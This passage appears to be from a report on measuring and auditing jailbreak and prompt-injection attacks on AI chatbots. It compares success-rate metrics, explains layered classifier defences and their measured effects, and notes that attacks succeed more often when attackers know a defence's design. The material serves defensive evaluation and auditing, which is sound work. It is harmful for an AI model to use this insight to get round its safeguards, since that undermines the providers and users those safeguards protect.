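Cisco's results for Anthropic and OpenAI are compatible with FAR.AI's zeros, because Cisco tested older models and measured how often attacks succeeded, whereas FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on at least 75% of the requests in an area. Suppose a test has ten requests and five attack prompts, and each prompt works on a different two requests. An attacker who tries all five prompts gets an answer to every request, so ASR@5 is 100%. But each prompt works on only 20% of the requests, so none meets FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

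A provider can also do well against one kind of attack and badly against another. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises results from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the second weakest of the four models in FAR.AI's comparison. These results don't conflict, because Argon is a newer model and faced a different kind of attack.

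Success rates also don't measure how much harm an answer could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for this. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale gives a jailbreak zero to three points for each of four qualities: how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that works every time but gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere would score zero on the first. The scale deals with cyberattacks, and the Forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

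### Repeating a test when the endpoint can change

A provider can retrain a model, move a classifier's threshold or edit a hidden system prompt without changing the model's name. Suppose a set of attack prompts succeeds on 30 of 100 requests in March and on 10 of 100 in June. The drop is unlikely to be chance, but the provider may have improved its defences generally or blocked only those prompts. If new prompts made with the same method still succeed about 30% of the time, the provider probably blocked only the old ones.

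Some attack results should become impossible to repeat as companies fix the weaknesses they reveal. FAR.AI sent the companies its unredacted findings before publication so that they could improve their safeguards. If its jailbreaks have since stopped working, that doesn't make the July results wrong. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive and worked on its comparison.

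Randomness in the replies can also lead someone to wrongly reject a report of a successful attack. If a successful prompt works again only 20% of the time, as in the Best-of-N experiments, someone who sends it five times has a 33% chance of seeing only failures. A tester should therefore send a successful prompt many times and report how often it worked. Even a temperature of zero may not remove all the randomness, because an endpoint's probabilities can vary slightly from call to call.

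Unknown system prompts limit how far an attack result applies. A chatbot's hidden instructions could make an attack easier or harder than it was for a researcher who called the same model directly. The researcher can report only the part of the prompt they control and note that the provider may have added more.

A reader can check a result, or at least judge what it covers, if the report states the following.

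| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model name, endpoint and dates | The provider may have changed the system since |
| System prompt, tools, reasoning level, temperature and length limit | Each can change the success rate |
| Types of harm, number of requests and how the testers chose them | Safeguards are much stronger for some harms than for others |
| Attacks tried, attacks left out and whether any adapted to the defence | A failure applies only to the attacks tried |
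| What the attackers knew and what feedback they received | A grader or a confidence score makes the search easier |
| Maximum and average target calls per request, including failed attempts and preparation | Without a common budget, as in *Fair ASR*, attacks are hard to compare |
| Whether the provider suspended bans or rate limits | An ordinary account might not have lasted |
| The rule for success, and the judge's error rates on this target | The same replies can give very different figures |
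| Success rate without any attack | Some requests may not need a jailbreak |
| How often each successful prompt worked again | One success may have been luck |

The prompts are the one item that testers often shouldn't publish. FAR.AI publishes a report without operational details and offers a full version on request to governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers.

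### What auditors could learn from more access

An auditor with access only to an endpoint can measure only the combined effect of its safeguards. Anthropic could measure the effect of each of its own safeguards because it can switch them on and off. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model with its safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. An outsider would have seen only the 0.5%, and couldn't have known that the success rate would be about 28 times as high if a software error or an accidental change of settings disabled the classifiers.

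Testing the parts separately also takes fewer queries. Suppose an input classifier lets through 1% of an attacker's prompts and the model independently answers 10%. Then 0.1% of attempts succeed at the endpoint, and an auditor needs 10,000 calls on average to see ten successes. With access to each part, the auditor needs an average of 1,000 prompts to get ten past the classifier and 100 to get ten answers from the model. The full system still needs testing, because a prompt disguised well enough to fool the classifier may also be harder for the model to understand.

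A version of the model without safeguards would help too. Sharma and colleagues used one to decide how much detail an answer needs to count as a success. FAR.AI had no such version of the models it tested, so it based its grading criteria on answers from a jailbroken model made by another company, DeepSeek. Those criteria can't show how much more the tested models might know than that model.

Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human red-teamers the details of every defence. Their own result for MELON supports this, since the attack's success rate rose from 76% to 95% once the attacker knew the design. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of the companies' own safety and security practices, as well as their models. For an endpoint, this could include whether staff respond to alerts and how quickly they ban an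 account, neither of which an auditor with an exempt account can observe.

The MELON result is also a reason for secrecy, because leaked design details would help attackers just as they help auditors. Sharma and colleagues left some details of their classifiers out of the paper for this reason, although they described the general design to their red-teamers. Richer output can expose the model itself, as when Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models. A model without safeguards would answer dangerous questions for anyone who gained access to it. Records of past attacks are mixed with customers' private conversations. The provider also has to vet each additional auditor, and someone could steal that auditor's account.

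Most of these risks come from letting material leave the company. A provider could instead have auditors send prompts to each classifier and to the unprotected model on its own servers, and let them take away only the results. But the provider would then choose its auditors and might see the findings first. Readers would also need to know who paid for the audit, which tests the provider refused, and whether the provider could stop the auditors from publishing.
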